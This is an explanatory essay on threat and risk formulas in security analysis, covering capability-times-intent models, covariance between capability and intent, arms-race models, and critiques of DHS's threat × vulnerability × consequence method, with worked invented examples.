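A regression that includes capability and intent only as separate terms assumes that power has the same effect in both rows. With equal numbers of people in each group, it would estimate that effect as 0.18, which is three times too high for the first row and much too low for the second. Researchers therefore add an interaction term, which is capability multiplied by intent:

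threat = *a* + *b* × capability + *d* × intent + *e* × capability × intent.

The effect of one more unit of capability is now *b* + *e* × intent. If threat is a sum, *e* is zero. If it is a pure product, *e* is positive and the other three coefficients are zero, as they are in the table.

The separate terms have to stay in the equation even if the researcher expects a pure product, because the intent scale may not use zero for no intent. Suppose threat equals capability times intent when intent runs from 0 to 6, but the survey numbers the same answers from 1 to 7. Threat is then capability × (answer − 1), or capability × answer − capability. The regression will give capability a coefficient of −1 because an answer of 1 stood for no intent, not because weapons reassure people. Without the separate capability term, the regression could not correct for the survey's numbering.

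Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale used to measure threat. The interaction in the table disappears if a researcher analyses the logarithm of threat, because logarithms turn products into sums. A rating from 0 to 10 may behave like the original numbers, like their logarithms, or like neither. People who rate a hostile neighbour at 9 have only one point left for a stronger one, which can also hide an interaction.

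A reversal occurs when greater power makes a rival more threatening in one row and less threatening in the other. Multiplying positive numbers can't produce a reversal, and no order-preserving change to the threat scale can remove one, so a reliable reversal would count against the formula on any scale. Smaller interactions are hard to detect. With four groups of equal size, the difference between the two effects of power has twice the margin of error of their average, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

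### When power makes people feel less safe

In July 2021, a survey experiment with 880 adults in Beijing tested the effect of their own side's power. Each imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually attacking with its nuclear weapons. Some, chosen at random, read that their own country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of stopping the nuclear programme by force. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack on the programme had a 10% chance of success.

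People leading the powerful country rated the neighbour as slightly more threatening than the other group did, with a regression coefficient of 0.25. The effect was about as large as that of national attachment or militant attitudes to foreign policy, which researchers already knew to influence such ratings. If people had gone by the stated chance of a nuclear attack, both groups should have given the same ratings. If they had judged the neighbour's capability relative to their own, those leading the powerful country should have felt safer.

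The experiment also found an interaction, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple formula predicts. Before reading the scenario, participants had said how far they agreed that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China. Greater power raised threat ratings most among those who agreed most strongly, with an interaction coefficient of 1.95. Under the formula, it should reassure these people most. If greater power cuts the neighbour's relative capability from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, the product falls by 0.24 for somebody who puts the neighbour's intent at 0.8, but by only 0.06 for somebody who puts it at 0.2.

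A larger experiment in May 2024, with 1,434 adults in the United States, added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with that group, participants leading the powerful country agreed more strongly that the neighbour had aggressive intentions (a coefficient of 0.24 on a seven-point scale). The effect on support for a preventive attack was much larger, at 1.21 on a ten-point scale.

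One explanation is that power makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which tend to exaggerate threats. The powerful group was more willing to take risky military action immediately, saw the situation as more urgent and was more confident in its judgment. In a statistical analysis, these answers accounted for the whole effect of power on perceived aggression. However, people told they had a 90% chance of success have good reason to act now, so their answers may reflect those odds as much as their instincts. In a separate experiment, Americans who had to answer quickly saw China as more threatening. This supports the idea that intuition raises perceived threat, but not that power makes people rely on intuition.

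Evidence from officials is consistent with this. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This held after allowing for membership of the ruling party, though people who accept the government's account of Russia's revival may also accept its account of Russia's enemies. In American foreign policy records from the Cold War, words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Officials discussing an enemy would naturally mention the forces available to fight it, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the experiments.

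These results don't show whether stronger countries feel safer overall, because the experiments fixed the chance of a nuclear attack at 10%. That removed deterrence, one of the main benefits of power. Real governments may gain more reassurance from deterrence than they lose through suspicion, which might help explain why Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that the stronger side felt less threatened.

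The formula doesn't specify how people make their estimates, so it could still hold if feeling powerful leads them to estimate a higher intent, which they then multiply by capability as before. But if power has also halved the neighbour's relative capability, the product rises only if estimated intent more than doubles. The American participants' belief in aggressive intentions rose only slightly, although their answers can't be converted into probabilities.

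The formula fits better if capability means what the neighbour could do regardless of the observer's own strength. A bomb that could destroy a city then counts as the same capability for every observer, and even a small rise in estimated intent increases the product. But a government then can't reduce the threat it perceives by becoming stronger alone. Its new weapons would have to change the neighbour's capability or the government's own estimate of the neighbour's intent, and the experiments suggest that they may raise that estimate.

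## What if capability and intent depend on each other?

Like the group that struck the port only when it had someone inside, an actor may be most willing to attack when it is most able to. Multiplying its average capability by its average intent then understates the threat, and in the opposite case overstates it. An identity from probability theory gives the size of the error:

E[C × I] = E[C] × E[I] + Cov(C, I).

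C is capability (the chance of success if the actor tries), I is intent, and E means an average weighted by probability. The left side is the average of the product, which the analyst wants to know. The analyst gets E[C] × E[I] by settling on one figure for each term and multiplying. The covariance, Cov(C, I), is the left side minus E[C] × E[I]. It equals the average, across all possible cases, of capability's deviation from its average multiplied by intent's deviation from its average.

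Suppose actor M is equally likely to have capability and intent both at 0.8 or both at 0.2. Actor N is equally likely to have capability 0.8 and intent 0.2, or the reverse.

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cases (capability, intent) | (0.8, 0.8) or (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8) |
| Product of the averages | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Average of the products | (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34 | (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16 |
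| Covariance | 0.09 | −0.09 |

M's capability and intent are either both 0.3 above average or both 0.3 below it. The product of the two deviations is 0.09 in either case, so the covariance is 0.09. N's capability and intent are always on opposite sides of their averages, so their covariance is negative. An analyst who reports only average capability and average intent would rate M and N as equal, although M is more than twice the threat.

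The error can be proportionally larger when hostility is rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a friendly-looking state is secretly planning a war. If it is, its intent is 0.5 and its capability is 0.9, because it has been preparing. Otherwise its intent is 0 and its capability is 0.4. Average capability is then 0.41 and average intent is 0.01, so multiplying the averages gives a threat of 0.0041. The true average threat is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.009, more than twice as much.

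### Do hostile states arm more?

An actor that wants to attack has a reason to acquire the means, so capability and intent can rise together. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), a draft game theory paper, shows that they do not always do so.

In Fearon's model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for another unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, and fails otherwise. Two identical states that are patient and value conquest enough will keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If both have *a* units, they stop when

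*a* + 1 < *m* × *a*, which means *a* > 1/(*m* − 1).

Each state stops at one unit of arms if an attacker needs three times as many as the defender, at three units if the attacker needs 1.5 times as many, and at eleven units if it needs 1.1 times as many.

In a more realistic version, extra arms raise the chance of victory gradually. Both states then stop arming at a higher level the "greedier" they are, meaning the more they value new territory. So among evenly matched rivals, greedier states tend to be more heavily armed. But very greedy states may fight at the outset if arming to a stable level would be worse for them than a war they have an even chance of winning.

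The relationship reverses when a greedy state faces a "security seeker", which puts no value on taking territory. The security seeker arms more on average, because it needs weapons to deter an attack, while its rival has no reason to pay for a large army that would gain it nothing. An analyst who treated the larger arsenal as a sign of aggression would suspect the wrong state.

The states in Fearon's paper mostly know each other's aims, and the paper doesn't estimate how often real rivals resemble either case. But it does show that "hostile states arm more" is an assumption that needs evidence, even if every state behaves rationally.

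### How strength changes intent

Capability can also affect intent. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, a state attacks whenever it has enough arms to win. Suppose it needs one and a half times its rival's arms, and the rival has three units. The state stays at peace when it has four units and attacks when it has five. It wanted the territory in both cases, but the probability that it attacks has gone from 0 to 1. If intent means the probability of an attempt, then a government's intent can change even when an analyst is right that its aims are fixed.

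Jervis thinks even a fairly satisfied state can be tempted to expand if it stands to gain enough. The temptation is weaker if extra weapons would bring no political advantage, or if the new territory would be costly to garrison.

Strength can also make a state less willing to attack, because it has less to fear. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence before it acts. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had the sea to protect it and could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, but British leaders rejected that claim.

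Jervis adds that this works best when what keeps a state safe is useless for attack. A mountain range protects a state without helping it invade anyone, but a state that is safe because it is more powerful than its neighbours can use that safety to exploit them.

Intent can also depend on how well weapons are protected. In a crisis, the owner of unprotected missiles has a reason to strike first, because an enemy might otherwise destroy them. Putting the same missiles in hardened silos makes them more likely to survive and reduces the pressure to use them, so capability rises while intent falls.

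### The security dilemma

One state's weapons can also change another state's intent. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping. But a navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, even if Britain had no intention of doing so.

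Suppose a government faces a neighbour with a capability of 0.5 and an intent of 0.2, so the threat is 0.10. The government buys weapons that reduce the neighbour's capability, its chance of success, to 0.4. If the neighbour's intent stays the same, the threat falls to 0.08. But if the neighbour fears an attack and becomes more willing to strike first, raising its intent to 0.3, the threat rises to 0.12. The purchase makes the government safer only if the neighbour's intent stays below 0.25.

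The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence has it, a state can restore its security by adding fewer arms than its rival added. If each side needs to add only half as much, an initial purchase of 10 units leads to replies of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The additions shrink towards zero, and the two sides end up with about 13.3 and 6.7 units more than they started with. If each side has to add 1.2 units for every unit its rival adds, the replies are 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or starts a war.

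Before 1914, most European leaders believed that attack had the advantage. Governments adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to each other's, and when war seemed likely, each side had a reason to move first. Jervis therefore finds it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war to expand or to protect its position, since war looked like the best way to do both. A frightened government can be as likely to attack as a greedy one, even though different policies would be needed to stop them.

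The dilemma is milder if governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. It disappears between states that see each other as allies. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more arms.

### Saperstein's model of capability and intent

The earliest mathematical models of arms races treated intent as fixed. Lewis Richardson, who began this work in 1919, described two rivals with a pair of equations:

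rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' arms. The terms *ky* and *lx* represent each side's reaction to the other's weapons, *ax* and *by* represent its reluctance to pay for more of its own, and *g* and *h* represent its standing grievances. If the reactions are strong enough, arms grow without limit, but the grievances never change. The model also leaves out the decision to attack, which is one of Fearon's objections to it. Jervis, however, thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well.

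The later models of friendship and hostility between states usually left out weapons. Saperstein thought it was common sense that "capability and mutual intent should profoundly influence each other", and combined the two in one model. He represented the outbreak of war as the onset of deterministic chaos, in which a rule with no randomness still produces unpredictable results because tiny initial differences keep growing.

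A standard example of chaos, much simpler than Saperstein's model, is the rule "multiply *x* by 1 − *x*, then by 4". Starting from 0.200, the rule gives 0.64, 0.92 and 0.29. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.64, 0.92 and 0.30. After ten steps, however, the sequences have reached 0.15 and 0.99. If capability and intent affected each other in this way, an analyst who had measured both almost perfectly still could not forecast their product for long. A covariance estimated from quiet years would not help much either.

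Saperstein (1994), in *Chaos As A Tool for Exploring Questions of International Security*, uses chaos to represent instability in a crisis and asks whether it makes sense to expect predictions at all. The warning is useful, but the step from chaotic equations to war is an analogy, and equations can also behave wildly because somebody chose the wrong numbers. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, extended Richardson's model to allow for alliances and peacekeeping, and tested it with random simulations and with data from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Many of the simulations failed to converge. If such models are so often unstable, instability in one of them is weak evidence that a war is coming.

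### Counting capability twice

Capability and intent can also be linked only in the analyst's reasoning. If an analyst has no good evidence of what a government intends and infers it from the government's weapons, she counts capability twice.

Suppose an analyst sets intent equal to capability, so that threat equals capability squared. If a state doubles its capability from 0.3 to 0.6, its threat score rises fourfold, from 0.09 to 0.36. With a fixed intent, the score would only have doubled. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so her ranking of threats will be the same as a ranking by capability. The intent column looks like a separate judgment but adds no information.

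Inferring intent from weapons can also badly misrank threats. Suppose a strong, friendly state has capability 0.9 and true intent 0.05, and a weak, hostile one has 0.3 and 0.6. The true products are 0.045 and 0.18. If intent is instead set equal to capability, they become 0.81 and 0.09. Two states with equal arsenals would always tie, but *War Is in the Error Term* points out that a uniform motive can't explain why states with similar power behave differently.

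Intelligence agencies seem especially prone to this mistake. Yarhi-Milo argues that they prioritise collecting data on an adversary's weapons, become expert in that data, and then use it to predict the adversary's intentions. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British assessments of Nazi Germany and on American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In her book on the same cases, she finds that intelligence agencies paid more attention than political leaders to changes in military capabilities. The leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on impressions from meeting their opponents. Their approach avoids counting weapons twice, but it doesn't make their estimates accurate, and her article doesn't try to judge who was right.

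Jervis describes another way governments read hostility into weapons. A government that knows its own arms are defensive may assume that everyone else knows it too. If a rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any country which thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union would look the same as an aggressive one.

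Weapons can sometimes be evidence of intent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour is hostile, then learns of a military build-up that is three times as likely from a hostile state as from a peaceful one. The chance rises to 25%. If she mistakenly adjusts for the build-up twice, she gets 50%. If a peaceful state would have armed just as heavily out of fear, the build-up is no evidence of hostility, and she should stay at 10%. If the neighbour is in the position of Fearon's security seeker, she should go slightly below 10%.

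Weapons are good evidence of intent only when peaceful and aggressive states would choose different ones. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinct and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, even aggressive states will buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove itself.

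Analysts can also look at what a state has done. Stigler suggests trying to make the case that an adversary is not aggressive, and observed in 2016 that Iran had started no wars since its 1979 revolution and had recently shown restraint when provoked. This evidence depends less on counting weapons, but it still depends partly on capability, because a weak state has few good opportunities to attack and its record may look peaceful whatever its intent.

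### Estimating capability and intent together

The most direct remedy is to estimate intent separately for each level of capability. An analyst asks how likely a government would be to attack if it had a particular arsenal. She then multiplies each level of capability by the intent that goes with it, and averages the products.

If she is also unsure of the government's aims, she can list joint scenarios. Yarhi-Milo sorts political intentions into three types. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power, status quo states want to keep their relative position, and opportunistic states would like more power but won't pursue it when the likely losses look high. The intent of opportunistic states should depend most on capability. The table applies these types to an imaginary neighbour, with invented numbers.

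| Scenario | Probability | Capability | Intent | Probability × capability × intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist and well armed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0400 |
| Opportunistic and well armed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0320 |
| Opportunistic and weak | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Status quo, armed out of fear | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.0070 |
| Status quo, lightly armed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
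| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.0808 |

The average capability is 0.50 and the average intent is 0.107, so multiplying the averages gives 0.0535. The true figure is 50% higher, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the two scenarios in which an ambitious state is well armed. If the analyst learns that capability is 0.8, only those two scenarios in the table remain, so average intent rises to 0.3 and the threat to 0.24.

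The probabilities are guesses, and a colleague could reasonably choose others. But he can object to a particular row, for example by arguing that a frightened state is more likely than an opportunistic one. That claim is easier to discuss than a covariance of 0.0273.

A more ambitious remedy is to model the actor's choice. Suppose a state attacks when its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose also that the prize is worth 10 and the analyst thinks the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. With capability 0.4, the state attacks if the cost is below 4, so its intent is 0.4. With capability 0.8, its intent is 0.8. The threat is again capability squared, but here squaring is correct because the state itself takes its strength into account when deciding whether to attack.

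Such a model makes explicit why capability and intent depend on each other, but it requires assumptions about what the actor values, what it thinks a war would cost and how its rivals will respond. An analyst who cannot judge a government's intent will often find these assumptions even harder to judge, and may do better with a list of scenarios.

### When the simple product is good enough

The simple product gives nearly the right average when the covariance is close to zero, and analysts can calculate the largest possible error before deciding whether to use a more complicated method. The covariance equals the correlation between capability and intent multiplied by their standard deviations, which measure how widely the possible values of each are spread. Since a correlation always lies between −1 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in either direction.

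Suppose capability averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and intent averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The product of the averages is 0.15, and the error can't exceed 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, about 3% of that product, however closely capability and intent are linked. Few threat estimates are accurate enough for this to matter. But the limit guarantees a small error only when it is small compared with the product. For the state with a 2% chance of planning a war, the covariance was only 0.0049, but that exceeded the 0.0041 from multiplying the averages.

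If the limit is too large to ignore, the analyst can ask an expert to estimate the actor's intent twice, first with its present arsenal and then with one twice as large. If the two estimates are about the same, and the expert can explain why, simply multiplying capability by intent is probably good enough.

An analyst can also check historical records, comparing how often actors attacked in years when they were strong and in years when they were weak. Attacks are rare, so the comparison may not prove much. Six attacks in 100 strong years and five in 100 weak ones would be consistent with no relationship, but also with strength doubling the rate.

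Pooling data from different actors can even reverse the apparent relationship between capability and the likelihood of attack. Suppose a cautious state attacks in 1% of the years when it is weak and 2% of those when it is strong, while a militant group attacks in 10% and 20%. Each is twice as likely to attack when strong. But if the state is strong in 90 years out of 100 and the group in 10, attacks occur in 3.8% of the strong years in the combined record and 9.1% of the weak ones. An analyst who relied on that record would wrongly expect each actor to become less likely to attack as it grew stronger.

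## Does risk equal threat times vulnerability times consequence?

Threat times vulnerability times consequence equals expected loss if each estimate describes the attacks people would attempt. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted this formula to rank the places it protects and to allocate money. Critics have shown that the formula can mislead when attackers study their options before choosing a target.

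### The three factors

In the formula, as in the DHS lexicon's definitions for calculations, threat is the probability of an attempt, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. According to *How Vulnerable Are We?* (2008), an ASIS International article for security managers, the department's National Infrastructure Protection Plan referred to the formula, and a framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses multiplied the same three terms. A DHS spokeswoman said the department would not favour any one method of risk analysis.

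Threat includes both capability and intent, because an actor seldom attempts an attack unless it wants to and thinks it can. But capability also affects vulnerability, since skilled attackers get past guards more often. Suppose an analyst learns that a group is less skilled than she thought. If it will therefore try half as often as she expected, she should cut the threat from 0.10 to 0.05. If each attempt is also half as likely to succeed, she should cut the target's vulnerability from 0.4 to 0.2, and the product correctly falls from 0.04 to 0.01. If the group will try just as often but fail more, she should keep the threat at 0.10 and lower only the vulnerability.

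Some analysts split threat further. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, describe a model by Paté-Cornell and Guikema in which threat is the probability of intent multiplied by the relative attractiveness of a particular attack. Intent covers whether a group attacks, and attractiveness covers where and how it does so.

### The risk to one chemical tank

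McGill and colleagues also break vulnerability and consequence into parts that engineers and guards can estimate. The example below applies their method to a tank of toxic chemicals, using invented numbers.

| Factor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.05 chance a year that a group attacks something × 0.2 chance that it picks this tank | 0.01 |
| Security success | 0.8 chance that guards detect and engage the intruders × 0.75 chance that they then stop them | 0.6 |
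| Vulnerability | 0.4 chance that security fails × 0.5 chance that the intruders then carry out the attack | 0.2 |
| Consequence | $500 million worst credible loss × 0.6 for the tank's fragility × 0.8 left after emergency response | $240 million |

The risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × $240 million = $480,000 a year.

The owner can now compare improvements. Better-trained guards who stopped 90% of the intruders they engage would reduce vulnerability to 0.14 and the risk to $336,000, saving $144,000 a year. An emergency team that prevented 40% of the damage instead of 20% would reduce the risk to $360,000, saving $120,000.

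McGill and colleagues call threat arguably the most uncertain of the three factors. If the true threat is 0.001, both savings are ten times too high, and neither improvement may be worth its cost. But the guards still save more than the emergency team, because the same threat multiplies both figures. An owner who has already decided to spend money on this tank can therefore choose between the two without knowing the threat, unless better guards also deter attackers. The threat matters much more to a government choosing between this tank and a bridge in another state.

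### How DHS ranked assets and divided grants

DHS used Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP), among other methods, to compare sites. White, Burkhart and colleagues examined whether it could serve as a general model for infrastructure, and describe it as a site-specific method. The version in J100-10, a water industry standard, starts from the consequences of an attack and scales them down by probabilities, including those for threat and vulnerability.

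In practice, DHS often left out part of the formula. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes how DHS chose which chemical plants to regulate. About 29,000 sites held enough dangerous chemicals that they had to fill in a first questionnaire. DHS judged about 6,400 of them risky enough to regulate and sorted them into four tiers. The reviewers found that the ratings seemed to depend almost entirely on how many people an attack might hurt or kill, and could not tell how threat and vulnerability affected them.

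The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that distributes most of its grants, simplified the formula differently. In 2008 it awarded more than 6,000 homeland security grants worth over $7 billion, and the five programmes that used some form of risk analysis accounted for more than half of the money. FEMA set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant, which removed it from the calculation. In most programmes it then weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%.

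Weights like these suggest a sum rather than a product, and the two can produce different rankings of applicants. Suppose a small city scores 0.9 for threat and 0.3 for consequence, and a large one scores 0.3 and 0.8. The small city ranks first if the scores are multiplied (0.27 against 0.24), but the large city ranks first if they are weighted and added (0.70 against 0.42). Population contributed most to the consequence score, and the reviewers concluded that FEMA was, to a first approximation, using population in place of risk.

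FEMA had practical reasons for this. It lacked the staff and time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, and in some programmes it cut the weight on threat to 10% so that the results would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. Congress had also guaranteed every state a minimum grant. The reviewers recommended that FEMA say openly that population density largely determined the grants.

### Cox's objections

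Tony Cox, who also criticized risk matrices, examined RAMCAP and its formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms. This is the same covariance problem with three terms instead of two, and it can lead analysts to rank assets in the wrong order.

Suppose a ferry terminal is crowded and hard to guard by day, with a vulnerability of 0.8 and a likely death toll of 100. At night those figures fall to 0.2 and 10. An office block has a vulnerability of 0.5 and a likely death toll of 70 at all hours. Each site has a 1% chance of being attacked each year, and an attack is equally likely by day or night.

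| | Ferry terminal | Office block |
|---|---|---|
| Average vulnerability × average deaths | 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 | 0.5 × 70 = 35 |
| True average deaths per attempt | (80 + 2)/2 = 41 | 35 |
| Expected deaths a year, from the true average | 0.41 | 0.35 |

An analyst who multiplies the averages will protect the office block first, although the terminal is more dangerous. She can correct this by treating day and night as separate scenarios, but only if she knows that the difference between them matters.

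Cox also argued that risk scores can't show how best to allocate defences. Suppose a port has a risk of $10 million a year and a bridge has a risk of $4 million. The government could spend $1 million to reduce either the port's risk to $9.5 million or the bridge's to $1 million. The port comes first in a ranking by risk, but the money would reduce risk six times as much at the bridge. A defender of the formula can reply that the analyst should calculate each risk before and after the improvement and rank the differences. This is a better use of the formula, and it is how the tank's owner compared guards with an emergency team.

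Even a ranking of differences fails when assets or defences affect each other, because the total risk is no longer the sum of the individual risks. Suppose either of two pumping stations can supply a whole city. Losing one costs $1 million in repairs, and losing both costs $500 million. A site-by-site analysis records a consequence of $1 million for each station and omits the $500 million loss from an attack on both.

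Finally, Cox objected that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. Experts who estimate the probability of an attack directly, without modelling how attackers pursue their goals, can give answers that are wrong or have no clear meaning.

### Ezell's defence of the formula

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the estimator currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from floods or reactor failures in this respect. Experts could, for example, judge how likely different attacks are by comparing how hard each would be to carry out.

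This modest claim has some force. A department dividing a budget has to compare very different dangers somehow, and a rough estimate of expected loss at least makes its assumptions visible. Ezell and colleagues had also acknowledged limitations of their method.

Gerald Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School, and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can use a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. If so, the attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero. Another attacker, unsure what would succeed, might choose the attack the experts rated most likely to work, which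 would make even a random ranking come true.

Keeping the assessment secret prevents this, but attackers can still learn things on their own that the defender doesn't know.

### What happens when the attacker does research

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know at the start that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with 0.6. Without a defence, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. The defences don't change the chance of success, which is all the attacker cares about, so they don't influence which target it picks.

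On these figures, B is the attacker's better option. An analyst using the formula would therefore give B a threat of 1 and A a threat of 0, and put the whole defence at B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 0.6 chance that the research shows B will succeed, in which case the attacker goes ahead with it. There is a 0.4 chance that it shows B will fail, in which case the attacker switches to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

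guarding B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

guarding both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. The defender's original estimates of success were accurate, but they did not allow for what the attacker would learn before choosing.

Brown and Cox list the attack probabilities for three situations. If the attacker can do no informative research, the probabilities are 0 for A and 1 for B. If it can research only B, they are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If it can research both and prefers A when both would work, they are 0.3 for A and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for B, and with probability 0.28 it finds that neither would work and does not attack. The same figures give the expected deaths under each defence.

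| What the attacker can research | Guard A | Guard B | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who knows that the attacker can't do any research should guard B. For a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that defence is the split, which leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B if the attacker has no information, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker can research both targets.

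Brown and Cox also say that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both targets, because only then might there be no attack. The probability of an attempt is indeed lowest in that case, at 0.72. But every attempt now succeeds, because the better-informed attacker gives up exactly the attacks that would have failed. The probability of a *successful* attack is therefore also 0.72, the same as when the attacker can research only B and higher than the 0.6 with no research.

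The multiplication still works in this example if the inputs are right. When the attacker researches B, the threat to B is 0.6 and its vulnerability is 1, because the attacker attacks B only when it knows it will succeed. The threat to A is 0.4 and its vulnerability is 0.3. With 1 million deaths for each success, the products are 600,000 and 120,000, and an analyst using them would split the defence correctly. But she would first have to model the attacker's decision to find those inputs, which is what Brown and Cox were asking for.

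### Why past success rates can mislead

Historical data have a similar weakness. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender knows how often two types of attack have succeeded but not who carried them out.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

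B is easier for both kinds of attacker, and A looks easier only because the elite usually choose it. A defender who sees only the first row concludes that A is four times as likely to succeed. If the defender then strengthens its defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The overall figures don't show who was acting, as with the pooled record of cautious states and militant groups.

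Ezell and Collins answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

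The counterexamples prove that the formula can recommend the wrong defence, but not that it usually does, and Ezell had called it only a first-order indicator. But even an indicator needs some evidence that it does better than random choice, and Brown and Cox objected that nobody had ever shown this for the formula. Their claim that expert forecasts of such events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses comes from Philip Tetlock's research on political judgment, which is suggestive but did not test DHS's estimates.

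### The National Research Council's review

In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reviewed six of the department's models and methods. It approved of treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, since this breaks a large problem into manageable parts. But it concluded that multiplying the three is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because they are not usually independent and each can change in response to the others. The committee added that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities and multiply those, but that a simple product can't represent how a choice that affects one factor alters the others.

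The same formula worked well for natural disasters. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails, and consequence is the damage to buildings. Engineers have river records and models of how levees fail, and they can compare their predictions with real floods. Even mature estimates can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Rivers don't respond to levees, but better protection can encourage developers to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage from a later flood.

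The committee found much less support for the terrorism figures. One project scored the vulnerability of a group of sites in Chicago, using illustrative data, at 52.48 before security improvements and 68.78 afterwards. The presenters called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether that meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% lower losses or something else. It noted that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, reversing the result.

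A toolkit called Terrorism Risk Assessment and Measurement had similar faults, but its users liked it. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used it to plan defences against a bomb at one of its facilities. A blast simulation showed the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had thought, and the authority then chose from several combinations of reinforcement and security. The committee valued this disciplined examination. But when the committee asked whether anyone had validated the toolkit, the contractors said only that experts had not seen it produce counterintuitive results, or that they had adjusted it when it did.

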